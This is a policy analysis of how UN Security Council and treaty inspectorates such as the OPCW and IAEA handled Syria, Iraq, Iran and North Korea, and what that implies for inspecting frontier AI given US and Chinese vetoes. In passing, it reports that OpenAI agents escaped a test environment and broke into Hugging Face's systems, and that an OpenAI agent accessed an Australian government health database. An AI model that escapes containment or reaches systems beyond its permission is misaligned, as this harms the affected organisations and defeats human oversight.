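Syria did not declare its entire chemical weapons programme to the OPCW. The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it reported repeated chemical attacks from 2014 onwards, mostly with chlorine. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors to look further. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 declared.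 Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels, according to *US welcomes progress in uncovering Syria's undeclared chemical weapons program* (Guldogan, 2026).

In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By then Syria's new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Syria*. By September it had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in what Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes as the first such efforts since 2014.

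Inspectors had held the right to enter any site since 2013, but they made these finds only when a government that wanted the weapons found showed them where to look. The joint mission removed a very large declared stockpile from a country at war, which no inspectorate had done before, but it was much less effective at finding the weapons Syria hid.

### Whether an agency may accept the work

An international organization has only the powers its members gave it, plus those it needs to do its job. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because that question fell outside the organization's responsibility for health. A treaty agency that accepts a task from the Security Council can face the same objection, because the Council's order binds the inspected state without changing the powers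 the agency's founding treaty gives it.

The IAEA's work in Iraq was harder to justify, because its Statute covers safeguards that states request or accept and does not mention dismantling a weapons programme. But the Statute requires the agency to act in line with UN policies on safeguarded disarmament, and its 1957 agreement with the United Nations commits it to give the Security Council information and assistance on request. Under Article 48 of the Charter, UN members must also carry out Council decisions through the agencies they belong to. A government on the IAEA's Board would therefore have had trouble justifying a vote to block the work.

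Critics raised the objection against the OPCW too, and an article on openDemocracy argued that the agency had gone into Syria "in contravention of its remit". The claim is weak on verification, because checking that a member destroys its chemical weapons is the OPCW's main job. It would have been stronger if OPCW staff had negotiated with armed groups or shipped nerve agent precursors across the Mediterranean. The joint mission gave those jobs to the United Nations and national governments, which kept the OPCW's work close to what its treaty covers.

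The OPCW's members were still uneasy about what they had approved, and they wrote into the decision that it "does not create any precedent for the future".

### The cost in members' trust

A treaty agency needs cooperation from all its members, and it can lose some of their goodwill by working for the Council against one of them. Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who worked as an inspector in Iraq and Syria, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that many people outside the West see such agencies as instruments of Western control. Their experienced staff and intelligence come largely from Western countries. A Council mandate can strengthen that impression, since inspectors searching for hidden sites need more intelligence than usual.

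Russia helped design the Syrian operation and voted for it, yet in June 2026 its delegate told the Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". The dispute was more about who was to blame for chemical attacks, which a later joint body investigated, than about removing the stockpile. No member has left the convention over either issue. The evidence so far suggests that Council work can make an agency's findings more contested, but not that it drives members away.

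Agencies can also lose independence when they have no Council mandate. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani, after the United States campaigned against him. An international labour tribunal later overturned the decision.

### What an AI agency's statute would need

The IAEA and the OPCW managed with general clauses and cooperation agreements. Founders of an AI agency could settle the main points in advance:

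- The agency may carry out AI inspections for the Security Council, including in states that have not joined. Neither earlier case tested this, because Iraq belonged to the NPT and Syria joined the chemical convention before inspectors arrived.
- The agency's board decides within days, by majority vote, whether to accept a request. The IAEA's Board approved the agency's monitoring role in Iran under Resolution 2231, whereas the 1991 request went straight to the Director General.
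- A separate team does the work, with its own budget and records. This would keep other members from paying for it and limit who sees model weights or dangerous capabilities.
- The agency may rehire former inspectors and take on experts for short periods, as the OPCW did for Syria.
- Inspectors and cooperating governments may copy, hold or move a prohibited model when the mandate requires it. Otherwise a ban on possessing such models could stop them from securing the evidence.

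The board's right to refuse would restrict the Council, but without it states might hesitate to join an agency that the permanent members could redirect at any time.

In return, the Council would get an inspectorate that already worked. Sellström contrasts the OPCW with the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating chemical and biological attacks, which has no permanent staff, accredited laboratories or logistical support. The joint body that named the users of chemical weapons in Syria also lacked permanent staff, and he estimates that it could work effectively for only about six months of each mandate. A treaty agency also has tested rules for handling samples and confidential information, which a new body has to write while it works.

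A standing agency can also keep a case open longer. When the joint mission closed in 2014, the OPCW still had Syria's declaration, unresolved questions about it and a treaty right to ask for answers, so it could resume the search after Assad fell. UNMOVIC had no such treaty right.

This arrangement depends on the agency existing before the crisis and on what its staff have practised. AI inspectors who had only audited declared data centres would have to learn on the job how to search for hidden ones, as the safeguards inspectors did in Iraq. The agency should therefore train them to do this before the Council asks.

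## What the veto does to a body after it has been created

A permanent member can veto the resolution that would create a Council body, as Russia did with the proposed tribunal for flight MH17. Once a body exists, the member can veto a resolution to close it or, if its mandate has an end date, a resolution to renew it. A veto preserves whatever would happen if the Council did nothing, so the founding resolution largely determines who gains from a later disagreement.

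A body with a sunset clause ends unless the Council renews it, so a single permanent member can end it by vetoing renewal. A body with an open-ended mandate continues until the Council votes to end it, and a single permanent member can veto that decision even if the other fourteen members support it. Under such a mandate, UNMOVIC continued for four years after its inspections in Iraq ended, until Russia, the remaining objector, abstained from the vote to close it.

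### How Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism

After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used there, but the mission had no mandate to identify who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to do that. UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel* reports that the vote was unanimous, so Russia supported it. The Council gave the JIM a one-year mandate and in 2016 extended it for another year.

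The JIM attributed six attacks. *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), by the members of the OPCW, summarizes its findings. The JIM held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Syria responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It held Islamic State responsible for attacks at Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016. Sellström, the JIM's senior scientific adviser, adds that helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders in the first three attacks and that Islamic State used sulfur mustard.

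The JIM's mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017, and its report on the Khan Shaykhun attack was due on 26 October. On 24 October, the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate. Russia wanted to discuss the report first, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*. When it failed to get the meeting adjourned, it vetoed the renewal. Two days later, the JIM blamed the attack on Russia's ally, the Syrian government.

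Russia said it wanted to improve the JIM, not end it. According to the UN's record of the 16 November meeting, *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, Russia's main complaints were that investigators had not visited the attack sites and had no full chain of custody (a record of who had held each piece of evidence). Russia's own draft resolution would have sent teams to Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat airbase.

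Other governments shared some of this criticism. China and Egypt also wanted site visits, and Ethiopia had doubts about the latest report. The JIM had stayed away from Khan Shaykhun because of the danger and the time that had passed. Sellström raises a different problem, saying that early in the investigation some of his colleagues were so sure who was responsible that they refused to consider other explanations.

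But Russia also rejected a draft that would have given the Council time to deal with these complaints. On 17 November, Japan proposed extending the JIM for just 30 days. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General would have had 20 days to propose changes to its structure and methods. *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel* (2017) reports that Russia vetoed the draft, and the JIM expired that night. It is hard to explain this veto by concern about methods alone. The British ambassador's explanation was that Russia would not accept any investigation that blamed Syria.

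### The OPCW takes over the task

Investigators kept confirming chemical attacks, but nobody had a mandate to identify who was responsible. Russia vetoed several attempts in the Council to restart investigations, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. In June 2018, at the request of eleven governments, the OPCW's members met in The Hague for a special session, where no state has a veto. The United Kingdom and thirty other countries proposed that the OPCW's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

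The table compares the votes in the two organizations. The OPCW figures come from McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in SIPRI's yearbook.

| Date | Where | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the JIM for a year (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew it for a year, with more attention to methods (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
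| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew it and order new site visits (Russia) | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew it for 30 days (Japan) | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW members | Let OPCW staff identify users in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | Adopted |

China, India, Russia and South Africa voted against the OPCW decision. Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that attributing an attack is part of that power. Iran said that the convention gave the OPCW's staff no right to attribute attacks, and other opponents thought the members would have to amend the convention first.

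Russia's argument is weak because naming an attacker does not coerce anyone. Iran's is more serious, since the convention does not mention attribution. The supporters relied on an article that lets the members oversee the convention and review compliance, and they kept the new power narrow. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team establishes facts but cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention.

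The team started work in June 2019 and had issued five reports by January 2026. It blamed Syrian government forces in four of them, for attacks at Ltamenah, Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita, and Islamic State in the other, for a second attack at Marea. For the Kafr Zeita report, OPCW (2026), the team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and affecting dozens more.

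Moving the investigations to the OPCW did not solve the problem of access. The team cannot compel anyone to give it evidence, and the Assad government never cooperated with it. Investigators could examine the Kafr Zeita cylinder because the OPCW had kept it in storage since April 2017. They got full access to Syria for an investigation only after Assad fell. Russia's complaint that investigators had not visited the sites therefore applied to both bodies, but Russia could not use it to stop the work at the OPCW.

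OPCW members also responded to the findings by suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to any state. They restored the rights in July 2026 in recognition of the new government's cooperation, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Stronger measures, such as sanctions that all UN members must enforce, would still have needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia could veto them.

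### The panel on North Korea

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the mandate of the Panel of Experts that reported on violations expired unless the Council renewed it. The Council created the panel in 2009 and renewed its mandate by unanimous vote for 14 years. By 2024 the panel had eight members, appointed by the Secretary-General, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

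Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the changes that Russia and China asked for in 2024 in return for another renewal. China wanted the panel to report less often and to get approval from the Council's sanctions committee before sending a report to the Council. Russia wanted the sanctions to expire every year unless the Council renewed them. Any permanent member could then have ended them within twelve months by vetoing the renewal, whereas under the existing resolutions Russia needed the agreement of the other four.

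The United States, which wrote the draft, offered to keep the panel's midterm report confidential and to have the Council review the sanctions by April 2025. It did not accept the yearly expiry. On 28 March, thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April.

Russia's ambassador said that the panel had become a Western weapon that recycled headlines and poor-quality photographs, and that the sanctions no longer fitted the situation, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The United States said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's ambassador, whose government accused Russia of buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, compared the veto to destroying a security camera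 to avoid being caught. The Russian and American explanations are compatible, since a government can sincerely think a panel is biased and also have something to hide from it.

The veto left every sanction in force. North Korea and its trading partners have the same duties as before, but the Council no longer has independent experts to report who breaks them.

### What a voluntary replacement can do

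In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the reporting. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No permanent member can veto the team, because it does not need the Council's permission to publish.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's second report covered cyber operations and IT workers, according to the UK government's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*. Its next report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covered North Koreans working abroad, a practice the Council had ordered all states to end by 2019. The team told 35 countries about its findings before publication and included substantive replies. It estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North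 Koreans still worked abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, according to the governments' statement in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026).

The high estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the low one. The team relies on open sources and what its member governments choose to share, and neither of the two main host countries is a member. Like the new team, the old panel had no right to enter factories, but its Chinese and Russian members made its findings harder to dismiss as one side's view. North Korea calls the new team a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

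The reports have had some effect. In October 2026 the participating governments and the European Union said that the EU, Australia and the United States had based new sanctions on them, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026). China and Russia have no duty to apply these national and EU sanctions. The team's members see it as second best to the panel, and in September 2026 they urged the Council to bring back the panel at its former strength.

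### Resolution 2231 and the reversed vote

The Council tried the opposite arrangement for Iran. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments did not want to give up the UN sanctions if they would later need Russian and Chinese votes to get them back. Russia and China accepted a procedure, usually called snapback, that removed this need, and the Council adopted it unanimously in Resolution 2231:

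1. A government taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions resolutions apply again when the 30 days are over.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution in the second step, while one that wanted them to stay lifted could not use its veto and would need nine votes with no veto from the others. Snapback could be used only until Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

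The first attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran through snapback, in August 2020, failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to trigger it. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018 but argued that it could still trigger snapback because the resolution listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no further action.

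On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. Their power to restore UN sanctions this way would have expired seven weeks later. By then Iran had more than forty times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It got only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

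China, Iran and Russia called the result void. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in 2020 and that Iran had broken the deal first. The resolution's wording favours the Europeans, because a participant only has to believe that Iran is in serious breach, whether or not that participant has kept its own promises. But nobody had the job of deciding who was right. China and Russia hold that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that no UN sanctions remain, while Western governments apply the old resolutions in full.

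The inspectors gained little from snapback. In 2015 the Council asked the IAEA to monitor Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal, which went well beyond ordinary safeguards. By 2021 Iran had cut back much of this monitoring. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the last inspectors left in early July. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran warned it would drop the agreement if sanctions returned.

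Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. In November the IAEA's Board voted 19 to three, with twelve abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. At the end of 2025 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The bombing contributed more to this than snapback did, but the threat of sanctions had not persuaded Iran to open the sites. Iran's NPT safeguards agreement remained in force throughout, so Iran had a treaty duty to admit inspectors whichever side was right about Resolution 2231.

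Snapback's reversed vote brought back sanctions on Iran without Russia's or China's consent, but extending UN monitoring of Iran required an ordinary resolution, which either country could veto. Both vetoed an American draft to extend it in September 2026, The National reported.

### How members can weaken a treaty agency

No single state's vote can end the OPCW or the IAEA, but a group of members can block their decisions. The OPCW's conference needs two thirds of the votes cast to decide a matter of substance, and abstentions do not count. In June 2018 it passed the decision on attribution by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The decision would have failed if 18 of the abstaining states had voted no. An AI agency's members could split similarly over a finding against a leading AI power, and many governments that buy chips or cloud services from that country would have a reason to abstain.

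The rules are stricter in the OPCW's Executive Council, where a decision needs two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In October 2018 a budget that included money for the new attribution work fell one vote short, with 27 in favor, five against and eight abstentions. The full conference adopted it the next month by 99 votes to 27, after opponents had forced votes on three amendments and China and Russia had proposed sending the plans to a working group for review. These tactics can delay an agency's work, though they did not stop it in this case.

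Members of both agencies prefer to decide by consensus, partly because a government is more likely to cooperate with a decision it has not voted against. As long as members keep to this practice, each has something close to a veto. The majority abandoned consensus over Syria, and as a result the 2018 conference to review the convention ended without an agreed final document. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, nevertheless considered the money for attribution a notable gain.

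A large contributor can hurt an agency without winning any vote by not paying. American arrears hurt the OPCW this way in 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes away a member's vote only once it owes two full years of contributions, so a government can withhold a lot of money before losing its vote. Withholding money is the closest thing to a veto in a treaty agency, and only the biggest payers can use it. It works more slowly than a veto, and other members can make up the shortfall if they are willing.

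Members can also remove an agency's head. In 2002, at the urging of the United States, the OPCW's members dismissed José Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The vote easily met the two-thirds rule, though fewer than half of the states present supported the dismissal. The next head of such an agency would have good reason to avoid offending a major contributor.

The OPCW stayed open throughout and kept investigating Syria. The JIM's opponents needed only one well-timed vote to end it, while opponents of its successor repeatedly lost votes over several years.

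### Drafting choices for an AI body

If the Council created an AI inspectorate, an open-ended mandate would protect it best. The Council could still schedule reviews, as long as the mandate continued when members disagreed about the outcome. Permanent members may refuse to create a body that they cannot later end alone, in which case the inspectorate would need a sunset clause. The Council's vote for the JIM might not have been unanimous without its one-year limit. A long term, such as the ten years the Council gave the 1540 Committee in 2022, would give permanent members fewer chances to block renewal.

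The founding resolution could also let any nine members extend the mandate past its end date. The Council has not tried this, and permanent members might resist it as a way around the veto. But in Resolution 2231, these members agreed in advance on what would follow if a later vote failed.

Renewal dates should not fall close to the publication of sensitive findings. The fight over the JIM began two days before a report that everyone expected to be important. Egypt's ambassador argued that the Council should decide on the mandate separately from the reports, which is sensible but hard to do when both are due within four weeks. The founders of an AI body could set renewal for a fixed month and have inspectors publish each finding as soon as it was ready, so that other governments would already have read any findings that led a government to block renewal.

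The inspectors' mandate should last as long as the rules they check. Otherwise the inspectors could lose their mandate while limits on training runs stayed in force, as happened with the sanctions on North Korea. If the Council wanted chip restrictions to return automatically after a violation, the resolution would also have to restore the inspectors and their funding automatically. It should say which governments can start the procedure, whether they must have kept their own commitments, and who settles objections. Governments that considered the restrictions void would probably keep selling chips, so the automatic return would work best if the main suppliers had agreed to it beforehand.

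A treaty agency would need other protections. The treaty should authorize inspectors from the start to name the company and government responsible for an undeclared training run, so that finding one doesn't lead to a new fight over their powers. If members fail to agree on a budget, last year's should continue. A member in arrears could lose its vote after one year instead of two, though that would have little effect on a government that no longer cared about the agency. The treaty could also allow members to dismiss the agency's head only for misconduct that an independent panel has confirmed.

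## Why Council inspection cannot reach the United States and China

Careful drafting can protect an AI inspectorate only after the permanent members have let the Security Council create it. Most leading AI developers are in two of those members, the United States and China, and either government can veto a resolution to send inspectors to its own data centres.

### Where the models and the computing power are

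Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. American companies still led in September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Chinese companies had the best models whose weights anyone can download. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly more than two other Chinese models (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026).

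Computing power is at least as concentrated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had roughly 75% of the combined performance of about 500 machines and China had 15%. The shares are only a rough guide, because the data end in March 2025 and cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total AI supercomputer performance.

### What the two vetoes rule out

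The other thirteen Council members could not impose an inspection mandate on the United States or China, however serious they thought the danger was.

A mandate that exempted the permanent members might pass the Council, but it would leave out at least 90% of the computing power in that sample. It would also revive the complaint about Resolution 1540 that powerful states were writing rules for everyone else.

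The Council could instead inspect a single country, as it did with Iraq. But the permanent members often use their vetoes to protect allies. The United States has repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions critical of Israel, and China and Russia blocked new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022, although both had voted for earlier sanctions after its nuclear tests. American companies also own or rent many of the large data centres in allied countries, and inspectors there could see their trade secrets. That would give the United States a reason to veto an inspection even if it cared little about the host government.

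American companies may also keep more of their computing power at home. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump said he would ban them from building data centres abroad, although he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

### Possible ways around a veto

A party to a dispute need not abstain from votes under Chapter VII, so governments could try to use Chapter VI instead. Article 34 in that chapter lets the Council investigate any dispute or situation that might endanger peace.

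Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an AI agent from OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). After a break-in like this, the affected government could bring the case to the Council as a dispute with the United States and argue that the United States must abstain while the other members vote to investigate. The Council might even claim that the resolution is binding, because the International Court of Justice said in its Namibia opinion that Council decisions outside Chapter VII can bind UN members.

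The duty to abstain covers only disputes, so the United States could answer that a private company had caused a "situation" and that no dispute existed between the two states. Nobody enforces the duty, and permanent members have mostly ignored it for decades. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a draft calling on it to comply with a judgment it had lost to Nicaragua. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway said that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto stood.

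The Council has slightly more room in procedural decisions, which need any nine votes and cannot be vetoed. The Charter places Article 29, which lets the Council create subsidiary organs, under the heading "Procedure". In June 1945 the four governments that sponsored the Charter conference, including the United States and China, listed the creation of such bodies among the procedural decisions. The Council relied on this in September 1959, when it created a subcommittee on Laos despite the Soviet Union's vote against it. The Council's president ruled that the vote was procedural.

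The same four governments said that an investigation could start a chain of events leading to enforcement, so permanent members should be able to veto it. They also wanted the veto to apply to any vote on whether a question is procedural. The Laos subcommittee could only collect information, and the Laotian government had asked the United Nations for help. Nine Council members could perhaps create a similar committee to hear from AI researchers and company employees who were willing to talk, but it could not make anyone open a data centre.

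Since April 2022, General Assembly Resolution 76/262 has required the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a veto, where the government that cast it can explain its vote. The Assembly can criticize the veto but cannot overturn it. The United States co-sponsored this rule and has since vetoed several draft resolutions on Gaza, so the prospect of a debate does not seem to deter a government that cares about the outcome.

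Other states also cannot amend the Charter without American and Chinese consent, because Article 108 requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members.

### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 under the British presidency, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France called a meeting for 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

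Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also expected to speak, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), but later accounts name only these four.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for governments to license frontier AI. He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are.

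Amodei came closest to discussing inspection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such agreements would be easier to negotiate than general limits on AI development, but inspectors would still need access to the models to check compliance.

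The American government had rejected international control of AI before the Council met. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reported. In the Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said rapid progress was no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing good practice.

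This was settled policy. In February Kratsios had told a summit in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also complained, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), that UN talks on AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". A later administration could take a different view, and the previous one had brought AI to the Council, but a later administration would still have the same veto.

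China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded much more willing. He asked for a global governance system with technical standards and emergency measures as soon as possible, according to the Russian trade publication CNews. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead.

Fu wanted the system to be based on consensus, which would let China block any rule it disliked. In his reported remarks, he did not offer to open Chinese data centres. While the United States opposes any global body, China can support the general idea without having to say what access it would give inspectors. A vote on an actual mandate would be a better test of its position.

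The other permanent members were divided too. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for common rules within the United Nations and stronger safeguards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said public protection could not be left to companies and Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

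In December 2025 Slovenia drafted a statement committing Council members to keep following AI's effects on peace and security. It took no position on how to govern AI. Even so, France was the only permanent member to support it, joined by Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center.

These divisions fit the conclusion of *Aware but Unwired*, a study by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, that the permanent members lack the consensus for a dedicated Council body on AI. The Center finds that the Council has most of the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them. It expects the strongest resistance to be to rules on military AI, from the permanent members developing that technology. An inspectorate with access to frontier models would probably meet the same resistance, since many of these models also have military uses.

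### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington the day after the Council meeting. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

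In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each side would still test its own models. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if a company's AI agents broke into the other country's infrastructure and that country's government suspected a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu asking what will count as an incident and who will answer at each end.

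The two presidents met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump said there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

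Bessent said on 20 November that the United States and China had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article describes no way to check this promise. Trump said the same day that he and Xi had agreed to create joint safety mechanisms, but he did not explain what they would be.

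The rivalry continued that same week, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks. But Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

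### The debate of 24 November

The Council returned to AI in an open debate that Latvia organized on technology and conflict. Representatives of 85 UN members took part, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). The agenda, announced in WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), covered drones, mediation and peacekeeping, so the development of frontier models was a side issue.

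Secretary-General António Guterres called for shared methods to evaluate and verify the risks of advanced AI, with credible and independent oversight, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the foundations of international security, including the UN Charter and the responsibility of states, remained as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*.

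The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). It could help members understand technical evidence, but an informal group cannot give inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

### Whether a treaty would do better

A treaty agency would also need American and Chinese consent to inspect developers in either country. Consent would make access possible, but not necessarily likely. The permanent members have accepted inspections by treaty before, on very different terms.

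The United States and China have given nuclear inspectors less access than they have given other treaty inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. In 1967 the United States offered to accept safeguards at its civilian plants, partly to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. All five nuclear-weapon states later made *voluntary-offer agreements* with the IAEA, under which the state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The state can also take a facility off the list.

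The IAEA inspects only a few of the facilities offered to it, because its money is better spent in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States has also accepted an Additional Protocol, but excluded activities of direct national security significance. A voluntary offer for AI might similarly cover ordinary commercial data centres and leave out the ones that train the most capable models. Inspectors could still practise and test their equipment there, but they could not check the training that caused the concern.

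The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further, since China and the United States have the same duties as every other member. Both have admitted OPCW inspectors many times. In the United States, inspectors monitored the destruction of the declared stockpile, which ended in July 2023. In China, they have visited chemical plants and sites with weapons that Japan abandoned during the Second World War. No inspectorate created by the Council has had comparable access to either country.

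The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President deny any inspection that he determines may threaten national security interests. The Senate also made it a condition of ratification that no sample collected in the United States may leave the country for analysis. The convention contains no such exemptions, so a refusal could be legal under American law and still break the treaty. Other members could copy the exemption and cite the American example.

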